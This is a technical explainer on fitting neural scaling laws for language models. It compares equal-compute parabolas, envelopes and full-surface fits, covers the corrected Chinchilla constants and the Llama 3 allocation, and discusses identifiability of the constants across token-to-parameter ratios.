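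Hoffmann and colleagues' first method, the envelope, starts from whole training curves. They smoothed and interpolated the curves to get a loss for every run at any level of compute. The lowest losses at each level form the envelope, and they fitted the power law to the model sizes that reached those losses. Every point on the envelope came from the last 15% of its run, when the learning rate had nearly finished falling. This method doesn't require fitting a parabola, but it can only select sizes that were trained, so the estimated best size moves in jumps. Its 1,500 points are also far from independent, because they come from far fewer runs. Two recent studies of models trained on both text and images, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) and *More Than Seeing* (2026), compute the envelope as a check on their equal-compute estimates. In each study, both methods use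 the same runs, so they can agree even if the runs themselves have a problem.

### Why the parabola misses the minimum

Even if the additive law is exactly right, an equal-compute curve is not a parabola. Let $x = \ln(N/N^{*})$ be the distance from the true best size. At that size $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}$ and $\beta B/D^{\beta}$ are equal; call their common value $K$. Moving along the curve multiplies $N$ by $e^{x}$ and divides $D$ by the same factor, so

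$$L(x) = E + K\left(\frac{e^{-\alpha x}}{\alpha} + \frac{e^{\beta x}}{\beta}\right) \approx L(0) + K(\alpha+\beta)\left[\frac{x^{2}}{2} + \frac{(\beta-\alpha)\,x^{3}}{6}\right]$$

The first term in the square brackets is a parabola with its minimum at the optimal model size. The second term makes the curve lopsided. When $\alpha = \beta$, this term and all the other odd powers of $x$ vanish, and the fitted minimum is correct. If $\alpha > \beta$, the curve rises more steeply towards small models than towards large ones, which shifts the fitted minimum towards large models. The method then gives too large a model and too few tokens.

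How far the minimum moves depends on the range of sizes in the experiment. With fifteen sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, from $1/k$ to $k$ times the best size, the shift is approximately

$$\ln\frac{N_{\text{fitted}}}{N^{*}} \approx \frac{(\alpha-\beta)(\ln k)^{2}}{9}$$

Because $K$ has dropped out, the error does not depend on the compute budget, and every estimated size is wrong by the same factor. On a logarithmic plot, this moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so the exponent is right but the intercept is wrong.

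Czech and colleagues showed this with noise-free losses computed from known formulas. They used five budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP, with fifteen model sizes at each centered on the true optimum, and extended the fitted line to $10^{24}$ FLOP. With both exponents at 0.31, the method recovered the true optimum almost perfectly. They then tried the original Chinchilla constants ($\alpha = 0.34$, $\beta = 0.28$) and a strongly asymmetric surface ($\alpha = 0.465$, $\beta = 0.155$). The figures below are from the web version of their study. On the Chinchilla surface, the true optimum at $10^{24}$ FLOP is 4.04 trillion tokens.

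| Sizes sampled, relative to the best size | Tokens predicted, Chinchilla surface | Error, Chinchilla surface | Error, asymmetric surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 times | 4.02 trillion | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 times | 3.98 trillion | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| 1/8 to 8 times | 3.92 trillion | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 times | 3.83 trillion | −5.1% | −23.1% |

Real experiments usually correspond to the two middle rows. (For the widest range, Czech and colleagues also quote errors of 4.1% and 8.5%. Those are errors in the intercept, which is a logarithm; the table gives the errors in tokens.)

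For ordinary text models, even the Chinchilla column probably overstates the error. The two exponents in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit differ from each other by only 0.018, and in the opposite direction from Chinchilla's. By the approximation above, the method would then recommend 0.9% too many tokens when model sizes range from 1/8 to 8 times the optimum.

The asymmetric surface is best read as a stress test, because its optimum at $10^{24}$ FLOP is a model nobody would build, with under 4 million parameters trained on 45 quadrillion tokens. The web version cites a published model-size exponent of 0.73 for a web-text dataset to support its threefold ratio of exponents, but that is Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 result, which later work traced largely to counting and tuning. Other kinds of data provide better support. For example, one study of protein models in Czech and colleagues' later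 list implies a ratio above 3.

### Grids that miss the optimum

The simulations above center each grid, the set of model sizes trained at one compute budget, exactly on the best size. In a real experiment, researchers don't know the best size in advance, so they center the grid on a guess.

On a symmetric surface, an equal-compute curve bends more sharply further from its minimum. If most of the sampled points lie on one side, the fitted parabola takes on that sharper bend, and its minimum falls between the true minimum and the center of the grid. If every grid is centered on three times the best number of tokens, the fitted minimum is off by a constant factor across budgets, which again biases only the intercept.

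A drifting center is worse. Czech and colleagues placed the grid correctly at the smallest budget and let its center move steadily to three times the best token count at the largest. The fitted minima were then accurate at one end of the line and too high at the other, which tilted it. With the narrowest grid on the symmetric surface, the exponent for tokens rises from 0.500 to only about 0.504, but the resulting error keeps growing as the line is extended. These are the errors in predicted tokens at $10^{24}$ FLOP:

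| Grid | Symmetric, constant offset | Symmetric, drift | Chinchilla, constant offset | Chinchilla, drift | Asymmetric, constant offset | Asymmetric, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 times | +4% | +6% | +7% | +12% | +19% | +35% |
| 1/4 to 4 times | +3% | +5% | +6% | +10% | +14% | +30% |
| 1/8 to 8 times | +3% | +4% | +3% | +7% | +7% | +23% |
| 1/16 to 16 times | +2% | +2% | 0% | +3% | −2% | +14% |

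Narrow grids now do worst, because few of their points lie near the true minimum. Wide grids did worst when the grids were centered, so a researcher can't protect against both errors by choosing a width. The widest grid gives near-zero error for the Chinchilla surface only because two errors happen to cancel.

Czech and colleagues looked for these faults in the published curves of the Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek studies. Judging by eye, they found that some grids in each study miss the minimum, by amounts that vary with the compute budget. They did not estimate the resulting error for each study.

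### The Llama 3 allocation

Meta used the equal-compute method to plan its largest Llama 3 model, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. Its researchers trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, fitted a parabola at each budget, and modeled the best number of tokens as $0.29\,C^{b}$, with $b$ about 0.53. They extrapolated to $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, 3,800 times their largest experimental budget, and got 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta then built a model with 405 billion parameters. When extrapolating this far, even the third decimal of the exponent matters. With a coefficient of 0.29, $b = 0.530$ gives about 10 trillion tokens and $b = 0.537$ gives about 16 trillion.

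Czech and colleagues recovered the individual data points from the published chart and repeated Meta's analysis. Their exponent, 0.5368, closely matched Meta's. They then fitted the additive law to the same points. The plan from the equal-compute method used about 60% more tokens than the plan from the additive law.

To express the difference in units of compute, they calculated the "deadweight compute loss". The method recommends a number of tokens $D$, and the budget $C$ then allows a model of size $C/(6D)$. The fitted surface gives a loss for this plan. With the best split between parameters and tokens, a smaller budget $C_{\text{eq}}$ would reach the same loss. The deadweight compute loss is $C - C_{\text{eq}}$.

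For Llama 3, the wasted compute came to 6.5% of the budget. Czech and colleagues put this at \$1.4 million, with a 90% interval from \$412,000 to \$2.9 million, assuming that an H100 GPU costs \$2 an hour and runs at 50% of its peak speed. The dollar figure may be too low by about half. Meta reports 430 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 43% of the peak, so the peak is about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 50% of that peak, the wasted compute would cost about \$2.7 million.

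A simple approximation shows why such a large error in tokens wastes so little compute. Near the optimum, a plan with $r$ times the best number of tokens has an excess loss of $K(\alpha+\beta)(\ln r)^{2}/2$. A 1% increase in compute lowers the best achievable loss by 1% of $K$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{fraction of compute wasted} \approx \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,(\ln r)^{2}$$

With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, training on 60% too many tokens wastes just under 8% of the compute, close to the 6.5% for Llama 3. A 5% error, the largest in the Chinchilla column of the centered test, wastes less than 0.1% of it.

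Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* observes that equal-compute curves flatten near the minimum as budgets grow, and concludes that small errors in the split hardly affect a large model's performance. That is right for loss measured in nats, because $K$ shrinks as compute increases. But by the same formula, the fraction of compute wasted doesn't depend on $K$. Under the additive law, the same relative error therefore wastes the same share of compute at every scale, which costs more money at larger scales.

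### How much of the gap comes from the parabola

The shape of the curve accounts for little of the Llama 3 result. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free data from a surface fitted to Llama 3, whose two exponents are within about 3% of each other. They then applied the narrowest grid with the full threefold drift. The resulting error wasted 0.2% of the budget, or \$39,000 by their accounting. They conclude that the real runs have larger problems than this simulated drift.

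Their filtering experiment suggests what caused the gap. They removed points too far to one side of the fitted minimum and some isolated outliers. They also dropped whole budgets where the fitted curve bent downwards or where its upward bend was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The equal-compute method and the surface fit then gave almost the same plan, so careful use of parabolas can match the surface fit, at least on this dataset. On the Chinchilla runs, filtering cut the waste at Gopher's budget from 37.9% to 12.5%, which is still a substantial disagreement.

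Under the refitted Chinchilla law, equal-compute curves get flatter as the budget grows, and a curve at $10^{22}$ FLOP is only about a quarter as deep as one at $6\times10^{18}$. Czech and colleagues found little sign that the noise in the losses changes with the budget, so the minimum is harder to locate at the largest budgets, where the fitted line begins to extrapolate beyond the data.

For models of other kinds of data, the bias itself can waste a lot of compute. Czech and colleagues ran the same simulation, at the Llama 3 budget, with published loss surfaces for two such models. The waste was 8.0% for an audio and text model, whose exponents differ by a factor of about 1.56, and 10.1% for a sparse multimodal model, whose exponents differ by a factor of about 1.91.

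These percentages all measure the distance from a fitted surface, since nobody knows the true optimum. No one has trained the alternative Llama 3, which would have had over 600 billion parameters and used about 10 trillion training tokens. Czech and colleagues assume that the additive law is correct, and surface fits to the same data can disagree too. Their fits to the Chinchilla runs below $10^{21}$ FLOP give a model-size exponent of 0.557 or 0.567, depending on whether they fitted the loss or its logarithm. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, from a slightly larger set of the runs, imply 0.513. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) call the parabola's bias "perhaps unsurprising" and criticize the surface fit instead. On four sets of runs, including Llama 3's, they found other surfaces that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit but predicted quite different losses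 at larger scales.

If the surface fit is right about Llama 3, Meta's model is about a third too small for its training compute, but it also uses about a third less compute than the optimal model would for each token it processes after training. The deadweight loss leaves out this saving because it counts only training compute.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) keeps the equal-compute curves but replaces the parabola with another nonlinear formula to locate each curve's minimum. It obtains exponents of 0.52 for model size and 0.48 for data. Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the whole loss surface, using a technique called variable projection.

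Equal-compute runs are well suited to a surface fit because they cover a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios. With a fixed compute budget $C$, a model with $N$ parameters gets $C/(6N^{2})$ tokens per parameter, so sizes from 1/8 to 8 times the optimum cover a 4,096-fold range. If the optimum is at 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model gets 1,280 and the largest about 0.3. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* points out that this variation gives the fit information that runs at a single ratio don't provide.

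## Fitting the whole loss formula at once

A developer who plans to over-train a small model needs the full loss formula. The surface fit provides it by estimating all five constants of the additive law together, so Besiroglu and colleagues consider it the most useful of the three Chinchilla methods. But the search for these constants can go wrong without any obvious sign, and the Chinchilla study's faulty constants went uncorrected for two years.

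### The algorithm

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the surface in five steps:

1. Replace three of the constants by their logarithms, $e = \ln E$, $a = \ln A$ and $b = \ln B$.
2. For each run, predict the logarithm of the loss as $\ln \hat{L}_i = \mathrm{LSE}(a - \alpha \ln N_i,\ b - \beta \ln D_i,\ e)$, where $\mathrm{LSE}(x,y,z) = \ln(\exp x + \exp y + \exp z)$.
3. Subtract the logarithm of the measured loss to get the residual $r_i$, and turn it into a penalty with the Huber function, using $\delta = 10^{-3}$.
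4. Add up the penalties, and let an optimizer called L-BFGS adjust $e$, $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ until the total stops falling.
5. Repeat step 4 from a grid of 4,500 starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

The search runs over the logarithms of $E$, $A$ and $B$. The exponential of any number is positive, so the constants can't turn negative. Taking logarithms also brings them to a similar scale. In the refitted law, $A = 482$ and $B = 2{,}085$ become 6.2 and 7.6.

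The log-sum-exp form is the same additive law, since $\exp(a - \alpha \ln N)$ is the size term $A/N^{\alpha}$. Using it avoids handling extreme numbers directly. Across the starting points, the data term ranges from less than $10^{-20}$ up to $7\times10^{10}$.

*The Huber loss.* A residual in logarithms is roughly a percentage error, so 0.01 means that the prediction is 1% off. The Huber function penalizes small residuals by their square and large ones by their size:

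$$H_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|r| - \delta/2) & \text{if } |r| > \delta \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 10^{-3}$, the penalty switches from squared to linear at an error of 0.1%. A run that is 10% off therefore counts about ten times as much as one that is 1% off. With squared errors it would count a hundred times as much, and a single failed run could shift the whole fitted surface towards it. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a larger $\delta$ made the law fit the small runs too closely and predict the larger ones badly, and that a smaller $\delta$ made no difference.

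At each step, L-BFGS computes the slope of the total penalty with respect to all five parameters, estimates the curvature from how the slope changed over the last few steps, and moves towards the estimated minimum. It stops when its progress falls below a set tolerance. The local minimum it finds depends on where it starts, so the procedure runs it from a grid of starting points, with five values each for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $e$ and six each for $a$ and $b$.

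### Recovering the runs from a chart

To check the published constants, Besiroglu and colleagues needed the losses of the individual runs. The Chinchilla paper has a chart with one dot per run. A dot's position gives the model size and compute, and its color gives the loss. The file stores the chart as vector graphics, so they could read each dot's exact coordinates and color. They used the axis labels to convert coordinates to model sizes and compute, and the color bar to convert colors to losses. The bar has only 256 shades, which limits the accuracy of the losses to about 0.01.

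Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs and left five out of their main fit. These five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. They could not explain the higher losses.

In April 2024, the blog The Shape of Code repeated the extraction from the original file and found that Besiroglu and colleagues had misread the positions of some labels on the size axis, so their model sizes were off by up to about 10%. With corrected sizes, the bootstrap estimates (averages over many refits to resampled runs) were 0.33 for $\alpha$, 0.37 for $\beta$ and 1.80 for $E$, all within about one standard error of the replication's values.

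The small change is expected, because the misplaced labels mostly shifted the logarithms of the sizes and stretched them by about 1%. A shift changes only $A$, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that stretching divides $\alpha$ by the stretch factor. They saw no systematic effect on $E$, $B$ or $\beta$.

### What was wrong with the published constants

The published constants fit the recovered runs badly. Besiroglu and colleagues used the same formula and the same kind of fit, and found constants that give a lower penalty for 90% of the runs. They traced the misfit to two mistakes.

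The first is rounding. The Chinchilla paper prints $\beta$ as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. Because $\beta$ is an exponent on the number of training tokens, rounding it multiplies the data term by $(10^{11})^{0.0049}$ at 100 billion tokens, which makes the term about 13% too large. That adds 0.04 nats to the predicted loss, twice the gap between the Gopher-sized plan and the optimal one in the first section's table.

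The second mistake is that the optimizer stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up. The sum and the average have their minimum at the same place, but an optimizer stops when its progress falls below a fixed tolerance, and averaging over more than 400 runs makes every improvement more than 400 times smaller. The penalties were tiny even before averaging, since an error of 1% contributes about 0.00001, so L-BFGS stopped while the constants were still some way from their best values. Repeating the mistake on the recovered runs reproduces the published constants, which is also good evidence that the recovery was accurate enough.

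Early stopping also explains the Chinchilla paper's very narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the law to many random resamples of the runs and measuring how much the results varied. The optimizer hardly moved from its starting values on each resample, so the results were bound to agree. The published 80% interval for the model-size exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an interval about 50 times as wide. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would take about $50^2 = 2{,}500$ times as many runs as the 240 Besiroglu and colleagues used, or about 600,000. The Chinchilla study had between 400 and 500.

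Hoffmann and colleagues accepted this explanation. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed publicly in 2024 that averaging had made the optimizer stop early in the main fit and in the bootstrap.

### What the errors did to the recommended plan

The table applies the allocation formula from the first section to three sets of constants at Gopher's budget of $5.76\times10^{23}$ FLOP, and the last column gives the ratio at a larger budget. Comparing the rows shows how much the two mistakes matter.

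| Constants | $E$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Best size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Same at $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, as printed | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 153 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.6934 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 93 |
| Refitted | 1.8172 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 16 |

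(Besiroglu and colleagues describe the published constants as implying about 70 tokens per parameter, which lies between the first two rows.)

Rounding accounts for most of the poor fit. Once Besiroglu and colleagues restored the missing digits, the published curve looked almost as good as theirs on a plot. Yet the remaining misfit, though barely visible, causes most of the error in the plan, a factor of three between 59 and 18. A law can evidently fit the measured losses closely and still lead to a poor plan far beyond them. If the refit is right, a developer at Gopher's budget would waste about 20% of the compute by following the printed constants and about 11% by following the unrounded ones.

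Even the refit is sensitive to rounding. With its two exponents cut to 0.35 and 0.37, the best ratio falls from 18 to 16.

The correction strengthens the case for Chinchilla's rule of thumb. The published surface fit disagreed with the paper's other two methods, but all three agree when the optimizer is run to convergence. However, the constants that people most often copied from the paper came from the unconverged fit and are unreliable.

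People had copied them widely. Besiroglu and colleagues list an early version of the study by Sardana and colleagues on the cost of serving models, a study of the carbon footprint of training, and the planning of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model. Several of Epoch AI's own studies also used them, including one that estimated an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

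The blog post *chinchilla's wild implications*, which popularized the worry that developers would run out of text, used the same published constants. These constants exaggerate how much limited data raises the loss. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give a data term of 0.163 nats, while the refitted constants give 0.075. The model-size terms are almost equal, at 0.083 and 0.081. According to the refit, much of the loss in the published data term is irreducible.

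### The five omitted runs

The refit depends heavily on leaving out the five runs with very few tokens. When Besiroglu and colleagues included them, the estimated irreducible loss rose to 1.89 and $\beta$ rose from 0.366 to 0.452, with a standard error of 0.054 instead of 0.02. The data barely constrained $B$, which was estimated at 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650.

They report a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter for this fit and treat it as further support for the rule of thumb. But the constants they print imply only about 6 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute budget, or 780 billion tokens for a model with 123 billion parameters. Five runs out of 245 can change the plan by almost as much as the early stopping did.

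Leaving these runs out is defensible because the additive law fits them poorly and no developer would plan a large model with 0.4 tokens per parameter. But the case for about 18 tokens per parameter depends on that judgment, and the standard errors from the main fit don't include any uncertainty about it.

### Variable projection

The five constants are not equally hard to find. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are already known. Then $N_i^{-\alpha}$ and $D_i^{-\beta}$ are ordinary numbers that can be computed for each run, and the law is a linear formula in the other three constants:

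$$L_i \approx E + A\,x_i + B\,z_i, \qquad x_i = N_i^{-\alpha}, \quad z_i = D_i^{-\beta}$$

Least squares gives the best $E$, $A$ and $B$ exactly, in one step and without any starting values. The search then only has to cover the two exponents:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \left[\ \min_{E,A,B}\ \sum_i \left(L_i - E - A N_i^{-\alpha} - B D_i^{-\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

This technique is called variable projection, and Czech and colleagues recommend it for scaling laws. Their program tries a 32 by 32 grid of exponent pairs, solves for the other constants at each pair, and refines the best pair with an optimizer. The same number of trials in five dimensions would allow only four values per constant. The slopes for the refinement are also easy to compute, because $E$, $A$ and $B$ are already at their best values. Small changes in them have no first-order effect on the error, so the slope with respect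 to $\alpha$ or $\beta$ can treat them as fixed.

The main benefit of searching over only the two exponents is that an optimizer can find the minimum more easily. Near the best fit, the total error curves upwards steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The condition number is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest, and a high value makes the minimum hard to locate. On noise-free losses computed from a surface with $\alpha = 0.465$ and $\beta = 0.155$, Czech and colleagues measured a condition number of about $3.5\times10^{11}$ for the search over all five constants and about 11 for the search over the two exponents.

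The steep directions were mostly changes in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the flat ones were almost entirely changes in $A$ and $B$. An optimizer can fit the exponents quickly and then stop before $A$ and $B$ are right, because further steps barely reduce the error. But the first figure is huge partly because of the choice of units. Changing a coefficient of several hundred by 1 is a tiny relative change, so it has little effect on the error. The logarithms in the Chinchilla procedure remove some of that imbalance, so the figure probably overstates the difficulty Hoffmann and colleagues faced.

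Czech and colleagues then compared five methods on noisy artificial data from the same lopsided surface, using grids of model sizes whose centers drifted away from the optimum. They ran 9,216 fits per method. The table gives each method's largest error in the exponent for the best model size.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Equal-compute parabolas | 716% |
| All five constants, one random start, no logarithms | 296% |
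| All five constants, grid of starts, no logarithms | 74% |
| All five constants, grid of starts, log-sum-exp form | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

The worst case matters because a team usually runs a scaling study only once. But the test was harsh. It used two to four compute budgets with as few as four runs each, and noise ranging from the highest level Czech and colleagues observed in real experiments to four times that level. Variable projection and the log-sum-exp form had about the same typical errors. A careful fit of all five constants therefore works nearly as well, and the largest gains come from using logarithms and a grid of starting points. Variable projection is simpler to get right, and it is more useful for laws with extra terms, because only additional exponents enlarge the search.

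The one-step solution in variable projection requires squared errors in the loss itself. With the Huber function or with errors in the logarithm of the loss, the inner problem is no longer ordinary least squares. A researcher who uses variable projection therefore loses the Huber function's protection against failed runs and has to remove them beforehand.

The choice of penalty can matter more than the choice of optimizer. On 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs, variable projection and a direct search over all five constants gave identical results to four decimals when both used squared errors, with an exponent $\beta$ of 0.459. The exponent fell to 0.443 with squared errors in the logarithm of the loss, and to 0.408 with a Huber penalty. All three fits imply 6 to 8 tokens per parameter at Gopher's compute budget. This is close to the ratio from the replication's fit with the five unusual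 runs included, so the 217 runs probably still contained them.

### Reporting and sensitivity across the literature

Researchers could find the mistake in the Chinchilla fit because the paper described its procedure in detail and its chart happened to contain the data. Many scaling studies provide neither. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which state a quantified law. Of the 51, 23 don't describe how they fitted their curves, and 15 don't explain how they count parameters or compute. Analysis code is available for 19, and measured scores or model checkpoints for 17. Most of the papers that report their number of data points fitted the law to fewer than 50, and a majority report no meaningful validation of the law.

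Li and colleagues also found that many researchers avoid nonlinear fitting by taking logarithms and fitting a straight line. They advise against this because it changes how the errors are weighted. A straight line also doesn't match the additive law, because the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. Fitting one amounts to using a different law, in which size and data multiply and there is no separate irreducible loss.

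To see how much such choices matter, they changed one decision at a time and fitted laws to three collections of runs: their own, with models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, the recovered Chinchilla runs, and the runs of Porian and colleagues.

*Starting points.* On the Chinchilla runs, an optimizer started from the published constants ended almost exactly where it began, although the full grid of 4,500 starts found a better fit. On the runs of Porian and colleagues, four of the five ways of choosing starts gave very similar laws. The exception was starting only from the best grid point. On Li and colleagues' own runs, the results diverged, and the full grid gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's. They take this as a sign of many local minima. An optimizer that stopped too early on a nearly flat slope would produce much the same results, and Czech and colleagues' condition numbers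 make this a plausible explanation for at least some cases. Distance from Chinchilla's law is also a poor measure of quality here, since models trained with a different recipe on different text may well follow a different law.

*Loss function and optimizer.* Li and colleagues compared the Huber penalty on logarithms with a plain Huber penalty, squared errors and absolute errors. The choice changed the resulting laws less than most other decisions did, but the recommended amounts of data still covered a wide range. They also compared optimizers, including L-BFGS with different settings, BFGS, nonlinear least squares and a pure grid search. Many gave similar constants. Which ones deviated depended on the data, and the researchers saw no pattern.

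Adding losses from mid-training checkpoints brought the fitted laws closer to the published Chinchilla law and sometimes made them more stable. Discarding the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training gave the same general result. But the effect was unreliable and depended on the other decisions. Extra checkpoints also add less information than the same number of separate runs would, because losses from the same run are closely related.

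Decisions made before the fit mattered at least as much. When Li and colleagues gave every model the same learning rate instead of the best one for each, the fitted law changed greatly. They also fitted laws to subsets of the runs, split by tokens per parameter. Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, a law fitted only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter predicted an optimum below 18, and one fitted only to runs with at least 22 predicted an optimum above 22. A researcher who trains only on one side of the suspected optimum can therefore get a law that places the optimum on that side.

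## Why very different laws can fit the same runs

A law can have a low fitting error even when the runs it was fitted to don't determine its constants. Many combinations of $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may fit the same runs almost equally well and give different predictions only for larger models or other ratios of tokens to parameters. Statisticians call such constants unidentifiable, or poorly identified if the data constrain them a little. A better optimizer doesn't help, because the runs don't contain enough information to determine the constants.

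### Runs at a single ratio

Suppose a researcher trains every model on $k$ tokens per parameter, so that $D = kN$, and suppose that $\alpha = \beta$. The additive law then collapses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(kN)^{\alpha}} = E + \left(A + Bk^{-\alpha}\right)N^{-\alpha}$$

At ratio $k$, the losses depend on $A$ and $B$ only through the sum $\psi = A + Bk^{-\alpha}$. Any $A$ and $B$ that give the same $\psi$ predict the same loss at every model size, so further runs at that ratio can't determine $A$ and $B$ separately, however precisely the losses are measured.

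The two laws below both have exponents of 0.35 and predict the same loss for every run at 20 tokens per parameter. The loss columns show the predicted loss above $E$ for a model with 10 billion parameters.

| $A$ | $B$ | Loss above $E$, 20 tokens per parameter | Loss above $E$, 1,000 tokens per parameter | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.380 | 0.214 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 573 | 0.380 | 0.332 | 0.2 |

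For a developer planning to over-train this model, the predicted losses would differ by 0.12 nats, about six times the loss gap between the Gopher-sized and optimal plans in the first section.

In practice the exponents differ a little, and at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, only this difference distinguishes the two terms. The data term divided by the size term is proportional to $N^{\alpha-\beta}$. Over a fifteenfold range of model sizes, that quotient changes by 18% with the published Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, and by only 5% with the refitted exponents. The fit has to recover $A$ and $B$ from this small change, using noisy losses.

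In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues worked out how quickly the difficulty grows as the gap between the exponents, $\varepsilon$, shrinks. For a small gap, $N^{\varepsilon}$ is roughly $1 + \varepsilon \ln N$. The 1 duplicates the size term, so only the term $\varepsilon \ln N$ distinguishes $B$ from $A$. Curvature depends on the square of that term, so the condition number for $A$ and $B$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^{2}$, and halving the gap quadruples it. For the published Chinchilla exponents and a grid of 14 model sizes, the condition number is between 1,000 and 10,000. On that grid, the confidence interval for $A$ is about 10,000 times as wide as the one for the sum $\psi$.

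The placement of the runs causes this problem, so replacing squared errors with another smooth penalty generally doesn't fix it. Kricheli and colleagues prove the same growth for three other formulas, including the one from 2020.

Runs at a single ratio can still determine the three constants in the reduced law $E + \psi N^{-\alpha}$, which can then predict the loss of a larger model at the same ratio. The reduced law can't show how much of the loss comes from model size and how much from limited data. It also can't give the best model size for a compute budget, because an equal-compute curve passes through many ratios.

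### Testing a grid before training

Runs at several ratios separate $A$ from $B$ even when the exponents are equal, if the ratios are far enough apart. Kricheli and colleagues derived a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value of $\beta$. With the same model sizes at every ratio, a grid passes if

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(k^{-\beta}\right) \ \ge\ \frac{\left(1 + \operatorname{mean}\left(k^{-2\beta}\right)\right)^{2}}{\kappa}$$

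where the variance and the mean run over the ratios and $\kappa$ is the highest acceptable condition number, usually 100 in their study. The formula is an approximation for exponents that are nearly equal. A single ratio has no variance, so it always fails. With $\beta = 0.28$, ratios of 20 and 400 give 1.22 times the required variance, while 20 and 100 give only 0.48 times.

The test is hard to pass with over-trained models alone, because $k^{-\beta}$ changes little once $k$ is large. If the lower of two ratios is above about 290 tokens per parameter, the test fails however high the other ratio is. With the refitted $\beta$ of 0.366, this cutoff drops to about 77. A study of heavily over-trained models would therefore also need some runs at ordinary ratios.

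Out of 206 candidate studies, the researchers found 24 that fitted a law in both $N$ and $D$ to a set of runs they could reconstruct. Eleven of these designs have the required variance and 13 don't. The Chinchilla runs, with 151 $D/N$ ratios from 0.04 to 341, have 5.6 times the required variance. The model ladder for OLMo, an open family of language models, used ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 and has 0.47 times the required variance. Three designs used a single ratio. Most of the designs that fail fall short by less than a factor of four. The researchers take this to mean that the split between size and data is weakly determined, not that the fit is useless.

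The pass mark is partly conventional because this condition number depends on the units. If a researcher counted tokens in blocks of 20, the ratios 20 and 100 would become 1 and 5, and the design would pass even though the runs were the same. Kricheli and colleagues treat the formula as a preliminary check and advise computing the exact condition number for the planned runs. For ratios of 20 and 100 across their ten model sizes, the exact number is 80, which is acceptable.

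### Fixed and varied ratios in small models

To test the theory, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections. One design used twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with twelve dataset sizes, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens, so the ratio varied freely, up to about 55. They fitted four formulas to the runs from each design and used them to predict the losses of held-out runs with larger models or more text.

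The varied design had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Its fits explained 93% of the variation in held-out loss, compared with 84% for the fixed-ratio design. The fixed-ratio design predicted worse even though it fit the training runs better, explaining 98.5% of the variation there compared with 95% for the varied design.

The win rate overstates the amount of evidence, because the 1,500 comparisons come from only 50 combinations of text, formula and epoch. The fit was repeated 30 times for each combination, but no training was repeated. The varied design was ahead in 49 of the 50 combinations. The held-out set also favored the varied design, because many held-out runs used 300 to 401 million tokens. That is just beyond the largest dataset in the varied design, but for a small model it is far outside the fixed ratios. On held-out runs that continued the fixed-ratio pattern,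 the varied design won 72% of comparisons and was about even on two of the five text collections.

Varied designs had a smaller advantage when both designs had the same number of runs. When the fixed-ratio design failed the test, varied designs did better in 57% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the formula. On published runs from other groups, many with larger models, they did better in only 47% to 50% of comparisons at the usual pass mark. None of the fixed designs in that comparison used a single ratio, the case in which the theory predicts the largest difference.

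The main limitation the researchers acknowledge is model scale. In their theory, the growth rate does not depend on model size, but the exact condition number and the error from using an imperfect formula do. They also tested only one architecture, one training recipe and English text. Their proof that using varied ratios gives better predictions covers only the comparison with using a single ratio.

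In their fits to the Wikipedia runs, the best model size grows as $C^{0.36}$ with the fixed-ratio design and as $C^{0.68}$ with the varied one. Someone planning a thousandfold increase in compute would therefore choose a model 12 times as large using the first fit and about 110 times as large using the second. The second fit is also hard to trust, because its irreducible loss fell to zero, the lowest value allowed.

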